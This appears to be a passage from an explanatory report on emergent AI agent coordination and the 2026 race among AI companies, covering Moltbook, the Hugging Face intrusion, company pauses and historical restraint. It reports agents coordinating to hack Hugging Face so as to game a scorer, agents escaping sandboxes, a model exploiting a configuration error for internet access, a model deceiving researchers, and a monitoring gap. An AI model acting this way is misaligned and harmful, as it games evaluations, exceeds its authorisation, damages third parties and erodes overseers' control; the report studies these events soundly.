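*MoltNet* (2026) provides stronger evidence of coordination. It tracked 148,000 agents for a month and found that they adopted the customs of particular communities and corrected those who broke them. But the agents' models had been trained on huge amounts of human conversation, so the habit of correcting others may have come from that training. The agents also seldom formed relationships. According to Li, when one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated only about 1% of the time, compared with 20% to 30% in human networks. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that Moltbook may be only a thin imitation of human exchange, or that agents' social behaviour, if it exists, takes a different form.

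Moltbook was partly unintended and loosely coordinated, but nothing suggests that it had a goal. Weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 and then fell by more than 90%, and the site did nothing to bring them back. Security researchers found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents. Those people were free to leave at any time, and many of them evidently left.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

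In July 2026, AI agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The fullest account of their cooperation is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days.

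OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Each had to break into a program through one particular weakness, but the test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks cannot be done that way. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could find it. More than 50 agents joined this improvised message board within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files.

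The agents soon divided the work. About ten hours after the board began, a second agent with the same task as the founder arrived and started giving out assignments. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work traceable to this coordinator. Agents used words such as "owner", "hold" and "veto" to avoid interfering with one another, but they sometimes came into conflict anyway.

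Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, so that others could learn from the result. This resembles the self-sacrifice of worker ants, though the agents often had little to lose. Recruiters looked for agents that had almost used up their budgets, and told some of them that they had already lost their chance of a valid score. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single model, so a plan that made sense to one was likely to make sense to the rest.

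METR inferred the agents' motives from the reasoning they wrote out before acting. They wanted passing scores on tasks they could not complete honestly. They already had a way to produce the right answers but assumed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Hundreds of agents had organised themselves to deal with a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up.

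About 700 agents took part in the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but reasoned that it would help the group's research and that they should help their peers.

Nobody intended these agents to coordinate or instructed them to contact one another, but a researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain situations. That may explain why they treated a stranger's message as an assignment.

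The group was also goal-directed for a few days. It tried new approaches when old ones failed, and other coordinators took over as the first became less active. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents' runs ended at once, including those of all the main attack coordinators METR had identified. The investigators do not know why. The attack then faded, partly because it had revealed little about the scorer. Unlike Wheeler's ants, which could raise new workers to replace those they lost, the group got its new members from batches that OpenAI launched.

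The agents attacked Hugging Face, but no one had to work for them. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, and OpenAI later paused some of its training.

The evidence has limits. OpenAI set the range of dates that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information, although METR says that the report discloses any removal important to its conclusions. The investigators had too much text to read, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. They warn that it may have made the agents seem better coordinated than they were. The conditions were also unusual, since OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agents were working under reduced safeguards and that the main model was for internal research only. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards on its public products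 would have recognised the activity as unsafe, but this is the company's judgement of its own systems.

People stopped the attack but were slow to notice the behaviour that led to it. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026), that behaviour had appeared in OpenAI's research systems more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems for several days after Hugging Face shut them out.

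## The race to build AI, 2023–2026

Many people at the companies building the most advanced AI systems say they are in a race that no company can leave on its own. Their rivalry is a good test of whether people can slow a system they say they did not choose. Unlike the Skolt herders who bought snowmobiles, the participants are few, rich and well informed, and several have said publicly that they would like to go slower.

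The companies' leaders have acknowledged the danger for years. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Earlier that spring, an open letter had asked every laboratory to stop training its most powerful systems for six months, but no leading company announced such a pause.

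### Trading safety for speed

Ten years earlier, in *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) had worked out why such warnings might change little. In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

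A team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.5 scores 0.1. It loses to a less capable team, with capability 0.5 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.3 and then has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

The model also includes enmity, e, which measures how much each team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so it doesn't care who succeeds when e is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

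In an example with µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams start with every precaution, and neither knows how capable either of them is. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 1 more to it than losing, so it gains about 0.01. The cut also adds one percentage point to the risk of disaster if that team wins, which happens half the time, so it loses about 0.005. The team comes out ahead by making the cut, and the other team has the same reason to make one.

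Both keep cutting until their safety reaches 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 50%, so winning is worth only 0.5 more than losing. Neither team has a reason to change, because the gain and the loss from a further cut would both be 0.005.

The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give these chances of disaster for that case and for three variations on it:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
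|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Half the enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Skill matters twice as much (µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk, and so does making skill matter more, because teams then gain less by cutting corners. Extra teams usually raise the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. A larger field is then more likely to include a team strong enough to win without cutting corners.

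In the model, knowledge of capabilities is harmful because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a close rival takes risks to stay ahead. The model doesn't cover knowledge of how careful the teams are, so it doesn't count against letting outsiders inspect AI companies' precautions. Inspectors who could confirm that a rival was keeping them would make an agreement easier, as they would for the two insurers that each wanted to drop their reviews.

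The model has a single finish line and no small accidents for teams to learn from along the way, whereas the real companies have released one system after another and have had some accidents of that kind. Armstrong and colleagues also pointed out that teams could agree to be safer than the model predicts. The main question about the real race is whether the companies can reach such an agreement.

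### A pledge that came to depend on rivals

Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, made the best-known promise to stop. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out safeguards for each level of AI capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

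Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, so the company no longer promised to pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leading team in the model behaves similarly when everyone's capability is known, because its safety level equals its lead divided by e. If e is 1 and its lead is 0.3, it chooses a safety level of only 0.3. The real policy kept other safeguards, so the comparison applies only to the promise to pause.

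This is good evidence that competition affected what Anthropic was willing to promise, but people at Anthropic still made the change. A company can also rewrite a voluntary policy whenever it likes, and the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions by 8 July. The early pledges still had some value. GovAI notes that such policies served as a foundation for laws, which companies cannot rewrite, in California, New York and the European Union.

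### Asking for brakes

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. In akrolsmir's copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 267 of them withheld their names.

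Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the statement asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. It did not ask anyone to stop. According to The Decoder, its central claim is that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company but placed the need "at some point in the future", according to the text thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

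By September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought the time had come to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. AI was speeding up the development of its own successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a more capable group might do. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with an employee's access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He didn't want training to halt, but he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to study existing models.

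Rivals partly agreed with the Anthropic CEO's call for a slowdown. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised to admit evaluators. He had already told employees that OpenAI was open to slowing down but worried that competitors would not want to coordinate (Devor, *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat*). Elon Musk, who runs a third developer, endorsed the call. He thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

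A company risks little by saying that it would slow down if everyone else did, so the practical obstacles it names are more informative. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" without government support. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* explains that he wanted limited exemptions from competition law. Like the Staffordshire potters, he was asking the state for something that competitors could not safely arrange among themselves.

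### What happened when companies stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless stopped some of their work in 2026 without waiting for one another. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that, according to Altman, the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause training. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August and then restarted it. Anthropic, which had had less severe incidents of its own, halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

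OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This pause covered the training of its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted research environments, and they succeeded. The company repaired the flaws the agents found, restricted internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

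OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume frontier AI training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that METR and Redwood Research had separately found a weakness that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

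In late September, OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI said more mildly that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" (quoted in Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

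OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after the cancellation and days before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. In one test of agents, the new model beat the September model by 5.2% at less than a third of the cost, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). It was the first public model that OpenAI rated "high" for its ability to speed up the development of new AI. The cancellation kept a flawed product from customers but did little to delay the capabilities that worried Amodei.

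Anthropic's next delay is more informative because no accident forced it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier (most advanced) models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay let the company move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. The delay was still in effect in early December, and Amodei had said he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January.

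Anthropic's shares rose about 8% that morning to $98.85, although they had dipped below their initial offering price of $83 the week before. The rise does not support the belief that markets immediately punish a company for holding back, but one morning's trading is weak evidence, and any loss of customers would take months to appear.

These pauses do not show whether a company could survive a much longer one. Suppose, as a rough calculation, that the length of task a company's models can complete doubles every four months. A company that stops for 11 days while its rival continues falls less than 7% behind by this measure. After six weeks, the rival's models can complete tasks about 27% longer, and after a year, tasks eight times as long. A company can probably survive the first two gaps, but none has tried pausing for a year.

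Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found this so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He supposed that AI would need six more generations of Claude to become dangerously capable. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommended for a future law would add up to 360 to 540 days, close to the year or two he had hoped for. Even these totals overstate the delay, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait.

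Amodei presented these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The promise to admit evaluators has also weakened in practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says companies are letting evaluators in but not giving them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets.

### Who gains from talk of a race

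Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argued in 2025 that the race between the United States and China to build superintelligence was largely a story. He saw little evidence that China's government was pursuing that goal in the way American companies described. He argued that the story was useful to people who wanted less regulation, and that it could come true, because a country that believes its rival is racing has a reason to start racing too.

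Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but denies that anything about the future of AI is inevitable. He argues that new technologies develop in whatever direction makes money, and that regulation changes which directions do. He also points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it. The company was preparing to sell shares and boasting of a market worth $30 trillion. Amodei had called the money at stake in AI a "trap" in an earlier essay, which Quartz had interpreted as partly an attempt to position his company.

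A leading company can gain from a slowdown, because limits that apply to every company may preserve its lead. But the terms that Amodei later proposed would also constrain Anthropic. Regulators could block its training runs as well as its releases, states could pass stricter laws, and a company that obeyed the rules would still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness. His sincerity will be easier to judge if a bill with these terms reaches Congress and Anthropic's lobbyists have to support or oppose it.

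In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also argues that competition can improve safety, in what he calls a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies then often take an interest in the practice. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand, since it needs no central direction. The mechanism is plausible for practices that recruits can see and value, but it is less likely to improve a secret training run or persuade a company to give up a large contract.

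Thezvi thinks Anthropic's strategy encourages two races at once. Anthropic tries to lead in capability so that other developers will copy its safety practices, but its lead also gives them a reason to build powerful AI faster. If the practices they copy are still inadequate, the safety gained doesn't make up for the added speed.

### Those who refused to slow down

Not every participant says he wants to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, implied on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. His example weakens the claim that no company can hold back alone, though delaying one model did not take Meta out of the race.

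Donald Trump also rejected Amodei's proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In late September he promised never to "stifle" AI, then signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors. Alberto also quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. Unlike Trump, Gottheimer (2026), a member of Congress, called for clear, mandatory rules in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*.

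Trump's refusal matters because the government, unlike a single company, could bind all American developers at once and permit agreements that competition law makes risky. Parliament gave the potters the rule they wanted, but in 2026 the president turned the AI companies down. That was a choice by an identifiable person, but he gave the same sort of reason that the companies give, and no legislature has authority over both the United States and China. The two countries agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but this does not limit how fast they develop AI.

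### Rivals who held back before

Competitors have restrained themselves before, even when the stakes were high. In July 1974, Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms until they understood the risks. Laboratories were competing for discoveries, yet the moratorium appears to have held. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with safety rules. But the field was small, most of its money came from public funders who could enforce the rules, and the pause lasted only about seven months.

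Rival states have also restrained themselves together. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty. They held off for almost three years, even though France began testing in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. In 1963, the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground. Other countries could detect large explosions in the air, which made compliance easier to check. The treaty reduced radioactive fallout but did not end the arms race, because the signatories moved their tests underground.

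Biological weapons are a less comforting case. President Richard Nixon gave up the American programme in 1969 without waiting for anyone else, and an international ban followed in the 1970s. The Soviet Union signed the ban but secretly built a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The United States could act alone because it had nuclear weapons and thought it did not need biological ones. But nobody could inspect Soviet compliance, so the United States could not make the Soviet Union keep its promise.

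Only a few companies can train the most advanced AI models, and the huge data centres they need are hard to hide. But what happens inside a data centre is harder to observe than a nuclear explosion, and the companies expect to gain far more from AI than any government expected to gain from anthrax weapons. Past restraint over weapons makes an agreement on AI plausible, provided that outsiders can check whether each party is keeping to it, so evaluators' access matters more than the wording of the companies' pledges.

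### A system or a set of choices

By the four conditions, the race is only partly unintended. Nobody planned the rivalry as a whole, but each company's founders chose to enter it, and Anthropic's founders believed a careful competitor would make the race safer. The race is certainly coordinated, since the companies watch one another and respond. Subordination is weak for the people who do the work, because skilled engineers can usually find other jobs. At least one Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September over the danger. The public is exposed to the same danger but cannot withdraw from the race by resigning.

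Whether the race has a goal depends on why it speeds up again after a pause. OpenAI restarted its training each time because its managers wanted to, which is enough to explain the restarts. Stronger evidence of a goal would be a rival making up for progress that another company had given up. In November 2026, OpenAI released a more capable model while Anthropic was holding back. But the release came almost two weeks before Anthropic announced the delay in training, so it was probably not a response.

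The events of 2026 therefore look more like choices by identifiable people under competitive pressure than like an emergent system that overrules them. A handful of executives stopped training when they were worried enough, and none of their companies collapsed. Still, competitive pressure was part of the reason Anthropic dropped its pledge, and it gave Trump a reason to refuse. The delay that began in November could show how strong that pressure is. If Anthropic extends the delay well beyond January and keeps its customers and staff while its rivals go on training, other companies will find it much harder to claim that they cannot slow down alone.
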